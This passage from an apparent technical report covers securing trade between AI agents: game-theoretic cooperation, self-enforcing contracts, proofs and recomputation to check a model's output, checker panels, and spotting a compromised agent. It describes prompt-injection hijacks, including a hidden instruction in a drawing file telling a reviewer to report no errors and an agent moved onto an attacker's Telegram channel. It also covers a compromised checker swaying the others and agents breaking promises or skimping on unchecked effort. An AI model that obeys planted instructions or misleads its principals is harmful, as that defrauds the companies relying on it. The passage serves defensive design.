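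Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects for good. Cooperating is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting now is worth 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a general version of this result for players who care enough about the future.

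The threat fails if both sides know which order is the last, since neither can retaliate afterwards. Both then expect defection on the last order, which removes the reason to cooperate on the order before it, and so on back to the first.

Real orders can also tempt a supplier to cheat far more than these payoffs do. A supplier that earns $500 per order, but could keep one $8,000 prepayment and lose the customer, does at least as well by staying honest only if 500/(1 − δ) ≥ 8,000. This requires a δ of at least 0.9375, or about 16 expected orders. If the manufacturer prepays only $400, filling one order honestly earns the supplier more than keeping the prepayment.

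### A partner that can turn hostile

Now suppose that at the start of each round the partner turns permanently hostile with probability h, for example because an outsider hijacks its agent. The agent finds out only when the partner defects. Let V be the value of cooperating for as long as the partner does:

V = (1 − h)(3 + δV) + h(0 + δ/(1 − δ)).

With probability 1 − h the partner is still sound, so the agent gets 3 and the relationship continues. With probability h the agent gets 0 this round and 1 in every later one. Defecting now is worth

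(1 − h) × 5 + h × 1 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation survives if V is at least as large. Solving the equation for V and simplifying gives

δ ≥ (2 − h)/(4(1 − h)²).

Cooperation is sustainable up to an h of about 0.32 at δ = 0.9, and up to about 0.11 at δ = 0.6. Even a perfectly patient agent should stop cooperating if h exceeds about 0.36. If h is 2%, the figure used earlier for longer chains of agents, the required δ rises only from 0.5 to about 0.52, so a small risk of hijacking does not by itself make cooperation unreasonable.

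The model assumes that only the partner can be hijacked. If an outsider could also hijack the agent, the relationship would tend to end sooner, and cooperation would break down at a lower h. The model also assumes that the agent notices a betrayal at once and loses little from it. If the agent lost 20 points from a betrayal instead of scoring zero, the limit on h at δ = 0.9 would fall from 32% to about 6%. Prepayments and access to confidential files increase what the agent can lose, so they matter as much as the chance of a hijack.

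Like the other penalties, the loss of later orders can deter a dishonest supplier but not a hijacker.

### Forgiving accidents

Permanent retaliation ends a good relationship over one lost parcel. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport entered in Axelrod's computer tournaments, is milder: it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both tournaments, but it does badly when agents make mistakes. If two agents follow it and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Over a long series they average 2.25 points per round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are.

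Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. Per Molander analysed this generosity in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that it could take over in simulated populations where mistakes occur. Too much generosity makes cheating profitable. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 if the agent retaliates. If the agent forgives with probability g, the partner gains nothing overall by cheating as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2 (ignoring discounting), so g can be at most one third.

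Contrite tit-for-tat, which goes back to Robert Sugden's work in the 1980s, keeps track of who was at fault. An agent that defected by mistake accepts the retaliation and goes on cooperating. An agent that suffered an unprovoked defection retaliates until the partner has made amends by cooperating.

| Rule, if both sides follow it | After one accident | Against a permanently hijacked partner |
|---|---|---|
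| Permanent retaliation | cooperation ends | one loss |
| Strict tit-for-tat | they take turns retaliating | one loss |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | cooperation returns after two retaliations on average | one loss, then another every three rounds on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | cooperation returns after one retaliation | one loss |

Forgiving a missed delivery makes sense when it was an accident, but it is expensive when someone has hijacked the partner's agent. If the manufacturer prepays $800 a month and an outsider controls the supplier's agent for a year, the manufacturer loses $800 under strict tit-for-tat and about $3,700 under generous tit-for-tat. The one-third limit does not prevent this loss, because it makes cheating unprofitable only for a partner that values later rounds.

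Contrition looks like the best compromise. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod reported in 1995 that it restored cooperation quickly and without the risk of exploitation when the other players had also adapted to mistakes. But it requires both sides to agree on what happened. If the supplier's records show a delivery and the manufacturer's do not, each believes that the other defected first. The amends should also match the loss, because otherwise a covertly malicious supplier can cheat on an $8,000 order and then imitate contrition by accepting bad terms on a few $50 ones.

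After a single failure, the manufacturer often cannot tell which rule it needs. Suppose a sound supplier fails 5% of orders by accident, a hijacked agent fails every order, and there was a 2% chance that an outsider had just hijacked this one. After one failure, the odds are 5 to 2 that it was an accident. A second failure in a row is 20 times as likely from a hijacked agent, so the odds become 8 to 1 that the agent was hijacked. At these rates, it is reasonable to forgive one failure but not two in a row, provided that the order after the first failure is small. An attacker who knows the rule can still fail every other order, because it never fails twice in a row.

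### Programs that read each other's code

Retaliation comes only after the damage, but a binding commitment removes the choice beforehand and can make cooperation stable even in a single round. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program before it moves. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, each gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

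This program is fragile, because a single extra space makes two equally cooperative programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, proposes a sturdier program, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that when two such programs meet, both proofs exist, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's. The two programs can differ in wording, and neither cooperates with one that will defect.

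Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces proofs with simulation. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs simulate each other in layers, and each layer has a chance ε of ending the chain, so at ε = 5% the chain ends after 20 layers on average. A program that always defects against this one gets an average of only 1 + 4ε, or 1.2 at ε = 5%. The highest safe value of ε in this game is one third, the same as for generous tit-for-tat, because copying a simulated move works much like copying a previous one.

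Language models can write programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted strategies in Python, exchanged code before play and could rewrite it after seeing the payoffs. Some of their programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

In commerce, each side also has to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs. Attestation can provide evidence of that, with the weaknesses described earlier. The other side learns less from code that contains a language model, because nobody can work out what the model will do by reading its billions of weights. A hijacked agent also runs the same code as a sound copy, so an agent following the rule "cooperate with an identical program" would cooperate with it. The commitment is safer in a short, ordinary program that takes no instructions from the model, such as one that releases a drawing once payment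 is locked. A model should not read the other side's program either, because a comment in the code can contain a prompt injection.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

Agents can also negotiate terms in ordinary language and have software enforce them. Samuele Marro and colleagues studied this with funding from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says agents can put their agreements into smart contracts on a blockchain, creating enforcement that "cannot be undermined". The interview includes no measurements, and the claim is too strong because attackers have exploited smart contracts. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a benchmark of 405 contracts that were exploited between 2020 and 2025.

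*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) measures how enforced contracts change agents' behaviour. Marro is a co-author, and ARIA funded part of the work. Two agents negotiated in ordinary language, and another model turned their agreement into Python code. The researchers ran the code in an isolated environment, not on a blockchain, so the experiment does not test whether the enforcement withstands an attack. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent also chose high or low effort, which the contract could not observe.

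| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced written contract | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| neither of the two | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

The percentages show how often play reached the best joint outcome. Agents without special instructions mostly kept to a written promise that nobody enforced, and enforcement added nothing. Selfish agents needed enforcement, and even then they reached the best outcome only about 40% of the time, although they cooperated 82% of the time. They kept the terms that could be checked under the contract and saved effort on the rest, as a supplier might ship the right number of parts on time but skip the final polish.

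Huang and colleagues also prove that no contract can reach the best outcome if it cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions. They assume that in some of these situations, no available contract makes the best outcome stable among selfish agents. The conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption, so the theorem is little evidence of how common such situations are.

They recommend building agents that care about others' payoffs, but acknowledge that one selfish agent can make cooperation collapse. In the experiment, this concern for others came from a line in the prompt, which an outsider who can plant instructions may be able to override. A buyer may also not want its agent to give up the buyer's money to benefit the supplier.

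Enforced contracts did worse in a second game, in which agents shared a fishing pond. Agents wrote catch limits far below what the pond could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract in force was provably inefficient. Selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, even though the code cut their catch back to it.

Agents often fail to keep their promises to each other when nothing enforces them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a 4 × 4 board of coloured squares. Each player held mostly chips of one colour and needed the other's chips to enter some squares, so the players promised to supply the chips for each other's later moves. The six models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small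 Qwen-3-30B. Some failures were deliberate, and others happened because the player had run out of chips.

The researchers then let the players agree beforehand on squares that each would pay for. On boards where each needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% when code carried out the terms, and 46% when a judge model interpreted the negotiation instead. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with the judge's version made fewer further trades, often saying the contract meant they didn't need them. All six models tested are older ones. GPT-4.1 played each board five times per contract type, and the other five played each board only once.

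Neither experiment included a hijacked agent or one with a hidden harmful aim. The selfish agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment come closest, but they pursued a high score of their own, so a fine could influence them. Wyse and colleagues leave agents with misaligned objectives to future work. Their judge model is also as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other AI judge.

### Pact

An agent should also know before it signs whether the other side has a reason to keep the agreement. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language for this purpose, developed at the Basis Research Institute. The language builds on choreographic programming, in which one script describes a whole exchange and software derives each side's program from it. Every message then has a matching step that receives it, so neither side waits forever.

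Pact adds the participants' choices, what each of them values, and facts that neither controls. In a script for the machine parts, the supplier would choose a price, the manufacturer would choose whether to accept, and neither would control the quality of the parts. Each agent adds its own private estimates and calculates whether taking part is worthwhile. The script includes what each participant values but not how much, because a negotiator has no reason to reveal that honestly.

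Gopinathan and colleagues built a program that recommends choices by having each side simulate the other. In a sale of books of unknown quality, a buyer that reasons naively treats a high price as a sign of high quality, so the seller charges a high price for every book. A buyer that reasons more deeply trusts the price less. This reproduces part of George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, but the program calculated the result without testing any language-model agents. The formal definition of the language is unfinished. A user could probably add the chance h that the supplier's agent has turned hostile as another fact outside both sides' control, but the answer would then depend on how well the user had estimated h.

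### When a hijacked agent signs

A binding contract protects a principal from a hijack after signing. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent must attach to every action a proof that the action keeps to the agreed terms. The example travel contract allows a traveller's passport to go only to the consulate. When a planted message tells the agent to send it elsewhere, the software blocks the transfer without having to recognise the message as an attack.

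If the agent is already hijacked when it signs a contract, enforcing that contract helps the attacker. Planted text might persuade the purchasing agent to sign a contract for $8,000 of worthless parts every month for a year. Each payment would match the contract, so software that enforces the terms would make all twelve. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

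An agreement between two agents is weak evidence that the deal is a good one. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models, and the agents agreed in 98.9% of them. Many of those deals may have been worth making, but a manufacturer should not count on its agent to reject a bad one.

The harness should therefore hold the signing key and require a person's approval for any commitment above a set value. It should count the whole commitment, here $96,000, and not just the first payment, because an attacker can make that payment small. The person should see the terms that ordinary software extracts from the contract, not the agent's summary. If a model has translated the agreement into code, somebody also has to check the translation, which Huang and colleagues did not measure. A Ricardian contract, which ties a legal text to code,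 at least gives a person and a court something to read. According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*, the two companies claim that their agents negotiated, signed and carried out such a contract.

A cancellation period gives the principal time to find what approval missed. It could work like this:

1. Both agents sign, and the manufacturer's money goes into escrow.
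2. The contract software notifies both companies at addresses that the agents do not control.
3. For 48 hours either company can cancel with a key that its agent does not hold.
4. The period ends, the contract becomes binding, and only then does the supplier start work.

If the manufacturer takes m hours on average to notice a bad contract, and is equally likely to notice in any hour, the chance that it notices within T hours is

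1 − e^(−T/m).

With m = 24, a 48-hour period catches about 86% of bad contracts and cuts the average loss on a fraudulent $8,000 order to about $1,080. The period does not help a manufacturer that never reads the notices. European Union law gives consumers, but not businesses, 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so two companies that want the period have to write it into their contract.

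The right to cancel also weakens the commitment. A malicious buyer could sign with five suppliers, watch prices for two days and cancel four of the contracts. A cancellation fee of $80 would discourage this, and would cost an honest manufacturer much less than the fraud it avoids by cancelling. The cancellation period also has to end before either side performs. If the supplier had to reveal a drawing during those 48 hours, the manufacturer could read it and cancel. Waiting makes no sense for a purchase of a few cents that takes a second, so a budget has to limit the damage instead.

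Schneier considers smart contracts a mistake for a related reason, writing that "a human process is actually a security feature". Approval and cancellation restore part of that process, but they end before a long contract does. If a supplier's agent has a 2% chance of being hijacked each month, it has a 21.5% chance of being hijacked at some point in a year. A year-long contract should therefore let either company suspend later orders, with a fixed payment for work already under way.

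## Checking an agent's work with proofs, repetition and several checkers

Escrow, stakes and contracts all depend on somebody finding out whether the supplier did the work properly, which is harder when the work comes from an AI model. Suppose the supplier also sells design reviews, in which its agent uses a named, expensive model to look for errors in a customer's drawing. The manufacturer pays for a review and receives a page of text reporting no errors. The drawing may be fine, or the supplier may have used a cheaper model, or the model may have obeyed an instruction hidden in the drawing file.

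| Method | What a passed check establishes | Against a hijacked agent | Against a covertly malicious supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model again | the named model gave this output for this input | misses planted text in the input | catches a swapped model or an edited output |
| Zero-knowledge proof | the same, without revealing the model or private parts of the input | misses planted text in the input | catches a swapped model or an edited output |
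| Independent test | the output is right, as far as the test goes | can expose the damage | can expose the fraud, unless the supplier knows the test |

### Running the model again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and the software then picks one partly at random. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so the same model with the same input and seed should write the same text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, base a check on this:

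1. The two companies agree on the model, its settings and the seed.
2. The supplier sends the finished review.
3. The manufacturer feeds the input and the review into its own copy of the model in one pass. This often runs three to five times as fast as writing the text, because the model processes many tokens in parallel.
4. At each position, the manufacturer compares the supplier's token s with the token v that its own copy would have picked. If ℓ is a token's score, g its random number and T the setting for how much randomness counts, the gap is (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓₛ + T × gₛ).
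5. The manufacturer averages the gaps and rejects the review if the average exceeds a threshold taken from honest runs.

The threshold is necessary because honest runs can differ slightly. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On a busy server, the order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests are running. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and produced 80 different outputs.

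One changed token can alter everything after it, so comparing two finished texts would wrongly flag honest suppliers. The check avoids this by starting each comparison from the supplier's own preceding words. More than 98% of tokens then match, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from a cheaper 4-bit version of itself almost perfectly. Smaller changes are harder to catch. For one model, a slight increase in randomness was hard to distinguish from the normal differences between two types of chip.

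The shared seed also matters because methods without it can be fooled. Some earlier methods instead have the supplier report values from inside the model, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that a supplier could write any text, run the real model over it and report genuine values.

Other researchers try to remove the differences between runs. *Vosti* (2026) is designed to give identical scores, down to the last bit, however busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text normally, checks it afterwards and goes back if it finds a mismatch. If runs repeat exactly, a dispute can be settled by running the job again and checking whether the outputs are equal, as *EigenAI* (2026) does. But a single stray bit would then make an honest supplier look dishonest, and both sides need matching equipment. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model, input and seed can give different outputs on different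 chips.

The manufacturer can save money by repeating only some of the reviews. If it repeats 5% at random, a supplier that always uses a cheaper model has a 95% chance of being checked at least once in 60 reviews. But if the supplier cheats only once, on the review that matters most, there is a 95% chance that the manufacturer won't repeat that review.

Recomputation also requires the model's weights, the whole prompt and the seed. Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model have none of these.

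### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets the manufacturer check the computation without holding the model:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes every weight without showing it.
2. It runs the model and commits in the same way to the intermediate results.
3. It hashes the commitments to get random test points, which it therefore cannot choose.
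4. It shows that the equations linking each step to the next hold at those points.
5. The manufacturer checks this against the commitment, the request and the reply.

A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows why a few random points can be enough. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C = A × B, choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

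A × (B × r) = C × r.

If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a product C with any wrong entry passes the test with probability at most 1/p. For a prime of about 2.1 billion, that is less than one in two billion. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns directly takes 125 billion multiplications, while the test takes 75 million. Modern proofs use a related technique called sumcheck, which also works when the checker holds only commitments. A zero-knowledge proof adds random masks so that the answers at the test points reveal nothing about the weights. It can also hide the supplier's private instructions if the supplier has committed to them.

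Two systems published in November 2026 show the overhead of proving a model's output. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of open models. FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic, keeps the model's weights hidden. The figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

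| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use per token |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | about 110 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary fast serving | about 90 times | 72–94 times |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Time to check on one processor thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
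| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |

Sable's overhead is 41–50 times when compared with its own slower serving software. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is trivial for a review that protects an $8,000 order but too much for a request worth a cent. Proving times have fallen quickly. According to Infobae, an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model.

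According to Solberg, a Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices and the point where the model stopped. A FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely next token by default, and FlashProve does not check random sampling. However, each Sable proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model.

Both systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, so the supplier has to serve that version. In one test, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The mismatches don't necessarily make answers worse, because many different tokens can lead to an equally good answer. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

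### Proving only a sample

Song proposes proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation, which avoids the whole-number version. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

Substituting a cheaper model makes almost every piece of the computation wrong, so checking a few samples exposes it. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, a cheater could retry billions of times and still expect to fail. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its sampling method commits to a run of Llama-2-7B in about 6 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds.

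Sampling is a poor defence against small changes. If one piece in 1,000 is wrong, 105 samples find it only about 10% of the time. Song's default settings would accept a reply even if just under half of its tokens broke the rules, and the guarantee excludes minor tampering. A bank account number is a tiny part of a reply, so somebody who runs the genuine model and then changes the number could pass the check. For payment details, the manufacturer needs a proof of every token or, more simply, its own register of approved accounts.

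### A correct answer to a hijacked request

Suppose the drawing file contains a hidden instruction to report no errors, and the reviewing model follows it. Running the model again gives the same answer, because the manufacturer's copy of the model reads the same instruction. A proof would also pass, because the named model did produce that text from that file. Song notes that the proof does not cover whether outside tools' outputs are true. Hardware attestation does not cover this either.

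The harm can grow if the manufacturer treats a valid proof as approval of the review. A proof that hides the input also makes the hijack harder to investigate, because nobody outside the supplier can look for the planted line. The supplier should keep the full input and agree to show it to an auditor in a dispute.

Proofs are still useful against an outsider who breaks into the server and edits the model's replies, because the edited text no longer matches the computation. They also stop a supplier from charging for one model and running another. Unlike attestation, they don't depend on a chip that the supplier could tamper with.

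### Testing the result itself

An independent test ignores how the supplier produced the output and asks whether it is right. For the design review, it could work like this:

1. Before sending the drawing, the manufacturer adds five known errors to it and records them.
2. The supplier returns its list of errors.
3. Ordinary software counts how many of the five are on the list.
4. An engineer looks at the other reported errors, and the manufacturer removes the five it added.

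Suppose an honest review finds each planted error 80% of the time. It would miss all five planted errors only once in about 3,100 reviews (0.2⁵), so a report of no errors is almost certainly worthless. The manufacturer doesn't need to know whether planted text stopped the model from reporting errors or the supplier never ran it. But a malicious supplier could report all five and conceal one real flaw that it hopes to exploit. It could also ignore the rest of the drawing if the planted errors looked artificial.

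The same principle works for goods. If 10% of the parts in a large crate are bad, measuring 22 chosen at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one bad part. The manufacturer has to choose which parts to measure, because a supplier that knew the selection in advance could make sure those parts were good.

Some results have no such test. Nobody can immediately verify a forecast of steel prices or a judgement that a contract is fair. In these cases, companies tend to ask several checkers and compare their answers.

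### How many checkers it takes

A checker may be wrong, and a compromised one may also tell different colleagues different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault.

Suppose three companies have one checker each, A, B and C, and no one else to count their votes. A inspects the parts and tells B and C whether to pay. B and C then compare what A told them. B heard "pay" from A, but C claims that A told it "refuse". B cannot tell whether A gave them different answers or C is lying. If C is lying, B should follow A and pay. By the same reasoning, an honest C that heard "refuse" should follow A and refuse. So when A is the liar, B pays and C refuses.

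A fourth checker, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the others what A said, so each has three reports and follows the majority. If A lied, the three honest checkers hold the same three reports and reach the same decision. If A was honest and C lies, B and D each have two true reports against one false one. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved the general rule in 1980. To tolerate f faulty participants without signatures or a trusted counter, a group needs

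n ≥ 3f + 1.

Signatures prevent one checker from misreporting what another said, so fewer checkers are enough if messages arrive within a known time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the group needs 3f + 1 checkers to tolerate f compromised ones, even with signatures.

A trusted counter makes the problem easier, because each checker votes once and nobody relays anything. The honest votes only have to outnumber the faulty ones, so

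n ≥ 2f + 1.

When the manufacturer decides whether to release its own money, its harness can count the votes, and three checkers are enough to tolerate a faulty one. The larger number is needed when several companies keep a shared record and none will let another count the votes. Both formulas assume that every honest checker gives the right answer. An honest checker that makes a mistake counts toward f, just as a compromised one does.

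### Checkers that fail together

The formulas give the number of faults a group can survive, but not how likely it is to exceed that number. Four checkers without a trusted counter can tolerate one fault, so the danger is that two or more fail. If each is compromised 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of that is

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 1.4%.

If all four checkers run on one model and a common flaw causes every failure, they fail together, so the chance that two or more fail is 5%. The chance that all four fail rises from one in 160,000 to one in 20. A partly shared flaw also raises the risk. If two percentage points of each checker's 5% failure rate come from something that compromises all four at once, the chance that two or more fail is about 2.5%.

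The study by Kim and colleagues cited earlier found that language models share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Statisticians express this as the number of independent votes that would carry as much information. If the errors of k checkers have an average correlation of ρ, that number is about

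k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same 1,000 items, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

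Adding more checkers soon stops helping, because a panel can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent checkers, where ρ is the correlation between its members. At a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand checkers are worth fewer than three independent ones. Using different models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. At 0.24, a panel of any size is still worth at most about four independent checkers.

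These studies measured honest mistakes, so they do not show how often one planted instruction would hijack several models. But if all the checkers read the supplier's delivery report, an attacker can use it to reach every one of them, whichever models they use. The manufacturer can make the checkers more independent by giving them different evidence. One can read the carrier's record and another the warehouse's measurements, while ordinary software compares the invoice with the order.

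### One checker that never changes its mind

Companies often let checkers discuss a case before they decide, hoping that they will correct one another's mistakes. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied what happens when one of them has a fixed aim. They used a model of human groups that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. After each round of discussion, an agent's new opinion is

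γ × s + (1 − γ) × [α × b + (1 − α) × m],

where s is the opinion it started with, b its current opinion and m the average of the opinions it has heard, weighted by how much it trusts each speaker. The number γ sets how strongly its starting opinion pulls it back, and α how slowly it changes its mind.

Suppose five honest checkers think that the manufacturer should refuse a delivery, and a sixth, which is compromised, always says "pay". Each checker hears all the others and trusts them equally. With γ = 0 and α = 0.5, each honest checker gives half its weight to the other five, so the attacker gets 10%. The honest checkers therefore move 10% of the remaining distance towards the attacker's opinion in each round, and after ten rounds they have gone 65% of the way (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Because the attacker never updates, they eventually adopt its opinion completely, even if they trust it very little.

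The honest checkers stop short of this because they remain somewhat attached to their starting opinions. The middle column below shows where they end up on average when γ = 0.1. The last column shows what Abedini and colleagues measured with six language-model agents.

| Who talks to whom | Distance moved towards the attacker in the example | Honest answers that went from right to wrong in the experiment |
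|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks through the attacker | 82% | 65% |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 47% | 33% |
| Everyone talks through an honest agent | 30% | 24% |

The columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared. An attacker in the centre is so effective because the other agents receive messages only from it.

In the experiment, the agents spent ten rounds discussing multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools. Abedini and colleagues gave the attacker a random wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer. They counted only questions that the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. Afterwards, they fitted the formula to the probabilities the agents reported, and it explained 85–98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. It also predicted the last three rounds well from the earlier ones, but those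 rounds may be easy to predict because opinions usually settle within ten rounds.

Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally made the attack less successful, but did not cancel the advantage of a central position. Telling honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive also helped, though it made little difference with the smallest model. However, stubborn agents find it harder to agree when they should.

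### How far trust weights helped

Abedini and colleagues then tried to reduce the attacker's influence. The system's owner asked each agent ten questions with known answers and set its trust weight to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. The owner put this weight beside each of the agent's messages and told the other agents to follow those with the highest weights. The table shows the share of honest answers that the attacker turned from right to wrong.

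| Model | No weights | Weights from test questions | Attacker answers the test questions correctly | Same attacker, with later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

The weights worked well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start. But an attacker that behaved well during the test earned a high weight and then did far more damage than it could have without weights. Updating the weights on a random fifth of later questions removed most of this extra damage, though the average only returned to 22%, the same as with no defence.

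Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case because their attacker knew which questions were part of the test. An outsider who hijacks an honest checker after the test doesn't need to know this, because the checker already has the weight it earned on the test.

The method also needs questions with known answers. The manufacturer could mix old invoices with known errors into the checkers' normal work, as long as the old invoices look like real ones.

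### Voting before discussion

Checkers should therefore vote before they discuss the work. The manufacturer's harness can collect each verdict separately and reveal none until it has them all, so one compromised checker among six controls only its own vote and cannot persuade the others. *AgentCity* similarly requires an agent to record its work before anyone evaluates it, so that the agent cannot invent a record afterwards. Keeping checkers apart also makes it harder for compromised ones to coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary messages.

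A vote can, however, overrule the only checker that noticed the problem. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, far more often than the majority was. Discussion among the checkers could in principle recover some of the correct answers that were outvoted, but it also gives an attacker that won't change its answer a chance to sway the others.

A better rule is to let any checker stop a large payment by making a specific, testable claim, such as "the hole in part 4471 measures 8.2 mm instead of 8.0". A person or a measuring tool then settles the claim, regardless of how persuasive or trusted the checker is. If four honest checkers each raise false alarms on 5% of orders, independently of one another, about 18.5% of orders need a second look. If each second look takes 15 minutes and costs $15, the average is less than $3 per order. A compromised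 checker could still object to every order, but its claims would keep failing the test and the manufacturer could replace it.

If the checkers have to confer, ordinary software should pass on their messages unchanged. A coordinating agent that summarises each checker's view for the others is at the centre of the group, where a hijack does the most damage.

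## Detecting a compromise, withdrawing trust and restoring it

A failed check shows the manufacturer that one piece of work is bad. The manufacturer then has to decide whether the supplier's agent made a mistake or somebody has taken it over, and whether to keep dealing with the agent.

### What the other side can see

The manufacturer can't look inside the supplier's agent, but some signs of trouble are visible from outside:

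- The agent departs from the agreed task. For example, it should be quoting for part 4471 but starts asking what other suppliers charge.
- It makes an unusual request, such as a payment to a new account or a move to another messaging service. Reid and colleagues describe a test in which Zenity Labs used planted text to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram, outside the channels its owner had set up.
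- It fails a check. A signature may not verify, or a design review may miss every planted error.
- Its records don't match anyone else's. The agent reports that the parts shipped on Tuesday, but the carrier has no record of a crate.

The manufacturer's harness can raise an alarm when it sees such signs but, as with A-Trust, most alarms will be false if few sessions are compromised. Suppose 1% of sessions are compromised, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 sessions it raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% are real. Catching every compromised session would raise this share only to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. The most useful signs are therefore those that rarely appear in honest business, such as an account number missing from the manufacturer's register.

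The first response to an alarm should take little effort and be easy to reverse, such as holding the payment and phoning the supplier. If a second, independent check has the same error rates as the first, 77% of sessions that fail both are compromised, which better justifies cutting the agent off. But only 81% of compromised sessions fail both checks, so a session that fails just one still needs a closer look.

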